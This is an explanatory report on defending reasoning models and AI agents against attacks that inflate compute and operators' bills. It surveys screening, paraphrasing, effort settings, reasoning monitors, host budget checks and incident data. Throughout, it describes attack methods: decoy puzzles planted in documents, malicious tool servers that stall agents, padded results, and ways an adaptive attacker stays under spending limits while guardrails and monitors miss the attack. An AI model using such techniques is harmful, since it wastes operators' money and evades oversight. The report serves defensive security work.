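Operators can use an accurate token count to detect an attack only after the model has done the extra work. To prevent that work, they can screen outside text before the model reads it, limit the reasoning in each call, or limit how long an agent keeps making calls. Most methods researchers have tested reduce the loss without detecting the attack, and some make legitimate tasks fail.

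### Screening the text

Guardrails are classifiers that check text for harmful content or attempts to hijack a model. Kumar and colleagues tested the OverThink decoy on Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, and on two commercial products, Lakera and GA Guard, and none of them flagged it. A Sudoku grid doesn't violate content policies, and the planted text has none of the strange strings that jailbreak detectors look for.

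A perplexity filter failed to catch the malicious tool server built by Zhou and colleagues, which withholds its result until the agent has made several long calls. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A score of 13 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Gibberish scores high, so the filter rejects any text that scores above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues used the highest score of any legitimate tool description, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The malicious server's text scored 11 to 15 and the OverThink decoys 15 to 19, so both passed.

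Fluent instructions are predictable text, so this kind of filter is unlikely to catch them at any reasonable threshold. It should work better against meaningless prompts like ThinkTrap's, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it on those.

### Filtering and paraphrasing

An application can also rewrite a document before the reasoning model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on MuSR, the benchmark in which the model has to read a story to answer correctly. In one, GPT-4o kept only the parts relevant to the user's question, and in the other, a model paraphrased the whole document.

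| Defence | Planted text | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,174 | 544 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | General | 378 | 3,034 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted | 418 | 454 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | General | 348 | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted | 668 | 820 | 40% | 100% |

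For filtering with the fitted injection, Kumar and colleagues report 40% accuracy in their text but 30% in their table. In the text, they also describe the loss as roughly half, which fits 30% better.

In the general attack, the GPT-4o filter probably deleted the story and kept the planted puzzle. The planted text adds about 350 tokens to a prompt, and the filtered prompt had only 378. The replies were also entirely about the puzzle. GPT-4o may have kept the puzzle because it is presented as essential to the answer.

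Paraphrasing did much better against the general decoy than the paper's pessimistic summary suggests. Reasoning fell to less than half its clean level, and accuracy was 10 points below the clean run. Every accuracy figure in the table is a multiple of 10%, so the test probably used about ten questions, which would make 10 points a single question. Accuracy rose from 60% to 100% under attack with no defence, which shows how noisy these figures are.

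The researchers didn't filter or paraphrase clean stories, so the table doesn't show how much of the damage came from the attack and how much from the defence. The defence probably did some of it, because the paraphrased prompts were 43–70% shorter than the clean one, and summarising a murder mystery can remove clues.

Rewriting also costs money on every request, including those without a decoy. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, reading 1,520 tokens and writing 400 costs about 1.4 cents, while the general decoy adds 6.3 cents of reasoning. Without counting savings from the shorter prompt, the filter pays for itself only if more than a fifth of requests contain a decoy. A cheaper filter model would lower that threshold.

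The filter model also reads the attacker's text, so it can be attacked too. Zhang and colleagues cite *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies denial-of-service attacks on guardrails built from language models. GPT-4o is a safer filter than a reasoning model because it doesn't write hidden reasoning.

### Turning down the effort

If the planted text reaches the model, the operator can still set the model to reason less. Kumar and colleagues tested the general attack on o1 at all three of its effort settings.

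| Effort | Clean, reasoning tokens | Attacked, reasoning tokens | Added | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 4,595 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 6,562 | 9.7 |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 9,370 | 12.6 |

Going from high to low effort halves the tokens the attack adds, saving about 9 cents per request at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. The factor by which the attack multiplies reasoning tokens doesn't fall, because clean requests also use fewer tokens at low effort. An attacked request at low effort still uses six times as many reasoning tokens as a clean one at high effort. The medium-effort row matches the earlier five-question FreshQA test, so each of these averages probably comes from five questions.

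Some applications choose the effort level automatically for each request. Kumar and colleagues warn that an attacker's text could raise that level. They suggest basing the choice only on the user's question, which the attacker can't edit, but they didn't test this. In the results above, the decoy added 4,595 tokens even at the lowest setting, so the change would probably help only partly. The question can also be a poor guide to the work involved. For example, "Who is the murderer?" is short, but the answer depends on a story of several hundred words.

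A hard token cap limits the reasoning in a single call. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the reasoning and answer in an attacked request would cost at most 4 cents. But the user may then get an empty reply, which exposes the attack.

### Reading the reasoning

Kumar and colleagues also propose monitoring the reasoning with a small model or simple rules, since the attacked model solves the puzzle there in full. They mention earlier work in which pressure from the prompt made models write more cryptic reasoning, and leave how this would affect their attack to future research.

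Such a monitor has to read the raw reasoning, which is available only to the provider or to an operator who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic get a summary at most. The ChatGPT summary described earlier mentioned the planted calculation, so a monitor that reads summaries could catch some attacks, but by then the model would already have worked on the puzzle, and only the provider could stop it midway.

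Zhou and colleagues found some indirect evidence that monitoring a run can work. They gave the complete record of each run to two safety classifiers, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, and both often flagged runs that contained OverThink decoys. Llama Guard had missed the decoy in Kumar and colleagues' test, but that test used a different version of the classifier and placed the decoy in a retrieved document instead of the user's message, so it is unclear which change explains the different result.

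### Monitors and caps for agents

Zhou and colleagues tested the malicious tool server against the same monitors, which were two classifiers and a prompt asking the model whether it should abort its own behaviour. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The researchers' explanation is that the server presents the long calls as a required part of using the tool, so neither the model nor the classifiers treat them as off-task. The classifiers also check for harmful content, and a list of numbers isn't harmful.

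The attack is much easier to see in the token counts, which rose from 260 to 81,830 for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench. Zhou and colleagues recommend, but didn't build, defences that compare a tool's behaviour with a normal baseline.

In tests, limits on the tokens and tool calls in a session reduced the largest possible loss, but for most models the attack still succeeded at a high rate. It used as much of the allowance as it could, and the agent still finished the task. For example, a cap of 10,000 output tokens would limit the output cost to $0.20 at Claude Opus 5.5's price, compared with $1.64 for Llama's average attacked run, but it would still allow 38 times the normal output.

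A cap much closer to 260 tokens would stop the attack, but it would also stop honest tasks that need more. Zhang and colleagues showed the same problem with a limit of five consecutive rounds of tool use, which interrupted all 60 honest runs of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth step.

### Four checks before each call

Zhang and colleagues put their defence in the host, which runs four checks before each call and can refuse to send the next request. The limits below are for their moderate setting; they also tested a strict and a relaxed one.

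1. **Size.** The input may not exceed 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 over the session.
2. **Growth.** The host compares each input with the previous one. It stops the run if the input grew by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input.
3. **Repetition.** The agent may use tools in at most five consecutive rounds, with three calls per round and 15 in total.
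4. **Spending.** The session ends once its cost passes $0.10.

In the earlier example, the session opens with a 2,000-token prompt and each tool result is 3,000 tokens long. Each call's input is only 3,000 tokens longer than the last, an increase of 1.5 times the first input, so the growth check doesn't trigger. The sixth call would bring total input to 57,000 tokens, so the size check blocks it. The host pays for 40,000 input tokens instead of the 610,000 in the full 20-call session. The size check would also block the sixth call if a harmless tool returned results of the same length.

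The researchers replayed 41 recorded attack sessions at all three settings, and the checks stopped every one. The growth check mattered most. Without it, the other checks stopped five of the six attack styles two to four turns later, when the attacks had cost 4 to 15 times as much. The exception was the attack that sends the agent from tool to tool, which had already cost $0.128 when the checks stopped it. This exceeded the $0.10 limit because the host learns what a call costs only after the model replies.

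The growth check stopped only two of 1,050 honest runs, but those runs averaged about three turns, too short to reveal the problem with long tasks. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six attack styles and no honest runs. It was slower, though, and let through 26% of the attack on average, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth check.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the checks in live sessions. The checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next call, and a provider's size limit stopped the other two. In a separate test with Mistral's model, the host blocked all ten attacks and completed all 20 legitimate tasks. Those tasks had four steps, so they fit within the limit of five rounds.

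Few developers seem to build in such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software and found signs of any of the four kinds of check in only 71. None had all four. But the search covered servers and transport code, and the researchers argue that the checks belong in the host, so the results are weak evidence of how many agent programs have them.

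All four checks run between calls and can't shorten a single reply, so they don't protect an application that makes one call per question from an OverThink decoy.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The host can also save money by replacing old tool results with short markers instead of resending them, but Zhang and colleagues found that this breaks tasks that depend on those results. On each of two commercial services, the agent succeeded in 2 of 12 such cases, compared with at least 10 of 12 when the host kept everything.

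Their compromise was to use a fixed program, instead of another model call, to compress each old result into a short list of facts. Agents then succeeded on 10 of 12 tasks on one service and 11 of 12 on the other. On tasks that didn't need the old results, keeping everything cost 21% more than compressing on one service and 30% more on the other, so compression saved nearly as much as deletion.

The test suited compression because each result contained clear facts that a program could separate from filler. A web page or a long error report may be harder to separate this way, and an attacker could put the padding inside the facts.

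### A budget that grows with progress

Zhang and colleagues responded to the 60 interrupted runs by making the limit on consecutive rounds depend on how fast the conversation grows. The revised check interrupted none of those runs and still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but they designed it using the same 60 runs, so this isn't an independent test. With the revised check, the $0.10 spending limit ended 7 of the 60 runs early.

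They therefore designed a budget that starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 after seven of a task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host can verify each milestone itself. Progress reports from the model or a tool don't raise the limit, which matters because attacks like LoopTrap work by misrepresenting progress.

Agents running Mistral Small 4 completed 22 of 24 honest tasks under the growing budget and 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The researchers switched off the other three checks to isolate the budget's effect. The fixed limit stopped nine tasks early, and the growing one stopped none. The average cost per session rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

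The comparison doesn't include a fixed limit of $0.16, which would probably have let the same 22 tasks finish. Compared with that limit, the growing budget adds protection against attacks that stall the task. Such an attack never reaches seven milestones, so it can spend only $0.10 instead of $0.16. The 24 tasks contained no attacks, so the experiment measured only the benefit to legitimate tasks.

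Results under the fixed limit also depended on the order of the runs. When an agent worked on a task under the fixed limit first, it succeeded in 4 of 12 cases. When it ran second, with some of the text probably still cached by the provider and billed at a discount, it succeeded in 9 of 12. Under the growing budget, it succeeded in 11 of 12 in either order. The amount of work a dollar limit allows therefore depends on discounts that the operator doesn't fully control.

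### One budget for each step

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, also tie spending to verified progress, but they divide the task into steps in advance and give each step its own budget:

1. The host loads a fixed map of the task, with the tools each step may use and a test for whether the step is complete. The agent can plan freely within a step but can't change the map.
2. The host grants each step a token budget once. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew it.
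3. Every call goes through a gateway, which reserves the largest number of tokens the call could use, returns what is left over and blocks calls that the budget can't cover.
4. The host checks the step against the application's own records, such as an order database. If it is complete, the host passes a short structured summary to the next step instead of the whole conversation.
5. If a step fails or runs out of budget, the agent can draw on a shared recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the task's total allowance, permits three attempts per task and never refills.

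The budget for a step is

B = 1.02 × max(Y, q)

where Y is an estimate of what a demanding step needs, taken from honest training runs, and q is the most that the first request could use. If Y is 60,000 tokens and the first request has 5,000 input tokens and a 16,000-token output cap, q is 21,000 and the step gets 61,200.

Reserving tokens in advance prevents the overshoot that the spending check allows. If a step has 20,000 tokens left, the gateway refuses a call that could use 21,000, even if it would probably have used 6,000. The output cap also covers hidden reasoning, so the total can't pass the limit as long as the provider enforces the cap and counts tokens correctly.

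Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 mostly customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. They compared it with an agent that had the same task map but none of the limits. Without an attack, the two agents performed about equally. On Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the limited agent completed 86% and the other 83%.

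The table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen, with tokens per task.

| Attack | Without limits | With limits | Reduction | Tasks completed, without → with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to later requests, up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| One tool result padded to 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% → 48% |

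The reductions are shares of all the task's tokens, including the 180,000 that a run without an attack uses. Of only the tokens that each attack added, the limits removed about 96% for the padded result, 65% for the repeated padding and 30% for the false errors. The false errors added few tokens, so the limits had fewer to remove.

In the first row, the limits reduced total token use partly because some tasks were left unfinished. They did not reduce the tokens used per completed task, which came to about 482,000 for the unlimited agent and 495,000 for the limited one when tokens from failed tasks are included.

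Across all attack strengths, the limited agent with its recovery pool completed 58%, 64% and 55% of tasks under the three attacks, in the order of the table. Without the pool, it completed only 21%, 23% and 31%. Strict budgets alone would have limited the operator's spending but left most tasks unfinished.

The design also works only if the operator knows the steps in advance and the application's records can confirm each one. This is true of refunds and flight changes but not of open-ended research questions, which were among the easiest tasks for LoopTrap to prolong.

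### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops a fixed attack may fail once the attacker learns how the defence works. This matters most for paraphrasing, the host's four checks and *Bounded Autonomy*, because guardrails, perplexity filters and the monitors missed even attacks that nobody had tuned to avoid them.

Kumar and colleagues wrote their fitted injections to survive filtering. After the injections were paraphrased, reasoning was still 1.5 times as long as on a clean story, but the 276-token difference could be chance in such a small test. Nobody optimised a decoy to survive paraphrasing, for example by searching for puzzles that keep their structure when another model rewrites them.

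Zhang and colleagues went furthest in testing attacks that adapt. One of their six attack styles adjusts the size of its results according to whether the agent keeps going. They also invented seven sequences of token counts with full knowledge of the moderate limits, and calculated the cost of each without running a live model. None cost more than $0.105. One sequence grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just under the growth limit, but the size check stopped it on the third turn at a cost of $0.103.

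An attacker can stay under the limits and still raise the bill. The median honest session in the priced tests cost 1.4 cents, so an attack that stops just short of $0.10 makes a session about seven times as expensive. At 1,000 sessions a day, the daily bill would be nearly $100 instead of $14, and the attack wouldn't trigger any check.

Chen and colleagues fixed their attack texts in advance, so they didn't test an attacker who adapts. Under repeated padding, the limited agent did about as well as the unlimited one with up to three injections per task, but fell 14 points behind with four. The system allows three recovery attempts per task, so the agent may have used them all before the fourth injection. An attacker who knew that number could try to interrupt the task four times. If that worked, the spending limit itself would cause the denial of service.

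## Does growing inference compute widen the exposure?

Inference is the computing a model does to answer requests, as opposed to the computing that trained it. An operator's expected loss from planted content over some period is

loss = n × q × d

where n is the number of runs, q is the share of runs that read planted text, and d is the average cost that the text adds to such a run. All three could rise as people give models longer tasks and more tools. Falling prices and spending limits could keep d small enough that the rise hardly matters.

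### Longer requests

Zhang and colleagues cite a rise in the average number of tokens per request, input and output combined, from under 2,000 in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. These figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to more than 300 models. The researchers had token counts, timings and model names but did not see the text.

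The web edition of the study, OpenRouter's *State of AI*, shows that nearly all of the growth was in input. Since early 2024, the average input has risen from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400, mostly because of reasoning. (The newer averages add up to more than 5,400, so the two sets of averages presumably cover slightly different periods.) The table shows what both kinds of request cost at Claude Opus 5.5's current rates, along with an attack that lengthens the reasoning by 7,000 tokens.

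| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average input, tokens | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Average output, tokens | 150 | 400 |
| Normal bill | $0.009 | $0.032 |
| Bill under attack | $0.149 | $0.172 |
| Growth of the bill | 16.6-fold | 5.4-fold |

A decoy problem adds $0.14 to either request, so longer requests don't make this attack more expensive, but they make it harder to spot. An operator who watches the cost per request is more likely to notice a 17-fold jump than a fivefold one.

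The average also doesn't show which requests account for the growth. OpenRouter concludes that the median request is now part of an agent-like loop, but it published averages, and a minority of very long requests can raise an average without changing the median. If 90% of requests stayed at 2,000 tokens and the other 10% reached 36,000, the average would be 5,400. The breakdown by type of work suggests a similar pattern, since programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens while other categories have stayed short and fairly flat. The exposure has therefore probably grown most for coding agents, which also tend to have many tools.

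Some of the growth comes from counting the same text several times, since each request in an agent loop usually repeats the conversation so far. The data cover only one platform, stop in November 2025, and exclude people who use a chatbot through its own website for a flat fee.

### Longer runs and more outside text

Reasoning models processed a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the year, counting all their tokens and not only the reasoning ones. The share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call also rose through the year, apart from a spike in May that came mostly from one large customer. Both trends add potential targets, because overthinking attacks need a reasoning model and looping-tool attacks need an agent.

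An agent that makes more calls also tends to read more text written by strangers. If a fraction f of pages contains planted text and a run reads k pages, the chance of reading at least one such page is

q = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If one page in 1,000 is planted, a run that reads five pages has a 0.5% chance of reading a planted page, and a run that reads 50 has a 4.9% chance. The true fraction is unknown and varies by subject, but when it is low, the risk rises almost in proportion to the number of pages read.

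A single padded tool result also costs more in a longer run, because each later call bills it again as input. At Claude Opus 5.5's full input price, a 3,000-token result from the first call costs $0.11 in a 10-call session and $0.47 in a 40-call session. With the discount for cached input, those costs fall to about $0.017 and $0.035.

Add-ons can raise the cost of runs that never use them. Dong and colleagues note that OpenClaw puts the instructions of every enabled skill into every request. An attacker who gets a skill installed can therefore make the victim pay for processing those instructions during unrelated work.

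People on a flat fee don't see any of this on a bill, but their plans usually limit usage. Dong and colleagues point out that an attack can exhaust the quota before the task finishes and block later work.

### Falling prices and small bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability is falling, while the cost of running the most capable models is rising. Operators who are content with last year's capability will pay less and less for wasted tokens, but those who always switch to the best model may not. At OpenAI's current prices, 7,000 extra reasoning tokens cost $0.35 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.07 on GPT-6 Sol.

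Operators can also spend the savings on longer runs. If the price per token halves and an agent makes twice as many calls, a single padded result costs about as much as before. Falling prices therefore reduce the loss only if usage grows more slowly than prices fall.

Newer models might waste less compute because their developers train them to reason more briefly, but the OverThink results are mixed. GPT-5 added fewer tokens than o1, yet Kumar and colleagues report that newer generations reason more overall. A model that reasons briefly on ordinary questions may also still work through a planted puzzle, since the puzzle lengthened o1's reasoning even at its lowest effort setting.

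The measured bills support the more relaxed view. The most expensive attacked session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40, and the malicious OpenClaw skill increased token use by a factor of only 2 to 16. Caps can limit the loss further, and Gu and colleagues note that even a large factor may do no harm if the system has spare capacity.

But a small loss per session can add up to a large share of the total bill. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the median attacked session cost $0.72 and the median ordinary session cost $0.014. An operator with 10,000 ordinary sessions a day would pay about $140. If 1% of those sessions read the planted content, the bill would rise by about $71, or half. The tested sessions were also short, so $3.40 is not an upper limit for agents that run for hours.

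### Reasoning as a defence

Operators could reduce the exposure by letting models reason less, but reasoning also protects models against other attacks. In the January 2025 paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while attackers tried to get wrong or forbidden replies. More reasoning reduced the success of several kinds of attack, in many cases to almost nothing, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models to resist them. Some attacks were exceptions.

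The same paper describes "nerd sniping", in which an attacker draws a model into long, unproductive reasoning. The extra reasoning is itself the harm, so a larger allowance for it lets the attacker waste more compute.

OverThink, published a month later, turned this idea into a repeatable attack. In Kumar and colleagues' small test on o1, the planted puzzle added about twice as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, even though a model that reasons more could in principle recognise the puzzle and skip it.

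Lowering the effort setting to save money may therefore make the model easier to hijack, while raising it makes each decoy cost the operator more. The two studies used different attacks and measured different outcomes, so they can't show which loss would be larger. That probably depends on the application. A hijacking would do more harm than a 14-cent detour if the agent can send money or delete files, but the reverse may be true for a search assistant that can only write answers.

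### Overruns that nobody intended

Public reports of runaway agent bills show how much long runs can cost in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026, each documented in a public GitHub issue. Khan treats them as accidents and discusses deliberate attacks as a separate threat.

The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150, which dominates the total. A user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days, or about $59 a day. A single call by a component that monitored another agent used up to two million tokens. These losses are much larger than the cost of the $3.40 session, but they came from days of use or unusual faults rather than one short test.

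Khan's wider collection of 110 entries combines the 63 incidents with 47 missing safeguards, feature requests and borderline cases. Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step, account for 27 entries. In another 13, the conversation or prompt kept growing, and in 11, an agent passed work to several others that together spent too much. These counts are approximate because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the categories. Attackers exploit the same weaknesses, using a tool that keeps rejecting requests to create a retry loop, or a padded result to make the conversation grow.

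The entries don't show that the problem is getting worse. Khan counts 18 for 2023, 25 for 2024, 52 for 2025 and 15 for the first four months of 2026, but the number of agent projects and users also grew. The collection can't show how common overruns are either. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget settings or complaints about cost, then searched their reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop".

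To check for this bias, Khan also read 186 reported issues from 20 popular projects chosen without first searching for cost problems. Twelve of the projects had at least one likely case. The result supports the view that overruns occur in many projects, but it doesn't give a reliable rate because only one person classified the issues.

Developers often fixed the faults quickly, sometimes on the same day, but Khan found no case where anyone caught one before a user had paid for it. An attacker who used the same fault could likewise do damage until someone noticed the bill.

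### When a spending limit fails

Khan's experiments also show that caps don't always bound the loss. In one, three sub-agents shared a budget of $0.0006, and each needed a call costing $0.00023. Each checked the budget before its call and recorded its spending afterwards. In all 30 runs, all three checked before any had recorded its spending, so they all went ahead and spent $0.00069 in total.

When each sub-agent had to reserve money before making its call, none of the 30 runs exceeded the budget. The amounts are tiny, but the overshoot would grow with the number of sub-agents that check the budget at the same moment. An agent that starts many sub-agents at once is therefore more exposed to this fault than one that works step by step.

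Limits on the number of steps controlled spending less well than a dollar limit. In a retry-loop test with a limit of $0.0054, spending under step limits reached as much as 1,395% of that amount, or about 7.5 cents. Software that counted dollars did better, but it checked only after each call, so it let through one call that exceeded the limit.

Khan's own tool reserves the largest likely cost before each call and kept every tested session within its limit. However, it is a Rust library, and none of the 21 projects uses Rust. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, arguing that an output cap doesn't cover hidden reasoning. That conflicts with OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer guides, which describe caps that cover reasoning and the answer together.

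### Weak limits in popular agents

Agents can also run out of memory or disk space. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, searched 20 widely used open-source agents for such flaws. Their tool, AgentDoS, works in three stages:

1. It reads the agent's code to find operations that store data, and works out whether the agent deletes the data after one reply, at the end of the session or never.
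2. A language model writes ordinary-sounding requests that should trigger those operations, such as a request to download a file.
3. The tool sends the requests, measures how much memory and disk space they use, and rewrites the most effective ones until the agent stops responding or the time runs out.

AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of them, all in three projects, are now listed in CVE, a public register of security flaws. The search cost an average of $44 per agent in model fees, so an attacker could afford to do the same.

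One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 megabytes, and it limited the number of messages per session. But it never deleted the files, so an attacker could open new sessions and repeat the request until the disk was full. On a 10-gigabyte disk, that would take about 34 downloads.

AgentDoS shows that many developers had not limited what their agents consume, but it doesn't measure attacks that inflate reasoning or how many tokens an outsider could make those agents waste. Its attacker is a user who sends requests to the agent directly, and the researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, which made exhaustion easier.

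Luo and colleagues also doubt that attacks on the model itself would do much harm to an agent's other users, because agents usually rent models from providers such as OpenAI, which keep customers' workloads separate and manage their resources carefully. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of widespread outages, since the severe slowdowns in the ThinkTrap tests and in Zhou and colleagues' work happened on the researchers' own machines, not on a large commercial service. But the objection doesn't apply to denial of wallet, because a provider that handles the extra load still charges for it.

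Zhang and colleagues found safeguards in only 1.9% of the tool repositories they scanned. This points to the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence about the programs that run agents.

### A recognised risk without a confirmed attack

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Unbounded Consumption" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. According to *Denial Of Service*, a guide from Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI agents, the entry covers applications that allow excessive or uncontrolled resource use, which can lead to denial of service, financial losses and unauthorised copying of a model. Giskard also offers a test for reasoning attacks that compares response times and token counts.

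The listing shows that security specialists take the risk seriously, but not how often attacks happen. The category is also much broader than inflated reasoning, and covers careless developers who set no limit as well as victims of planted text.

This field evidence includes no confirmed case of someone deliberately running up a real operator's bill with planted content or a malicious tool. Khan's incidents were accidents, as was the misconfigured OpenClaw job that used 5.7 million tokens overnight. The AgentDoS flaws and the billing tests come from researchers attacking systems they had set up themselves.

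Attackers may have little incentive, since the money goes to the model provider and not to them. Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Khan included reports that described a loss or a mechanism, whether or not anyone had checked if an outsider caused the fault. A user whose agent repeated a step because of a planted page would probably have reported it as a bug.
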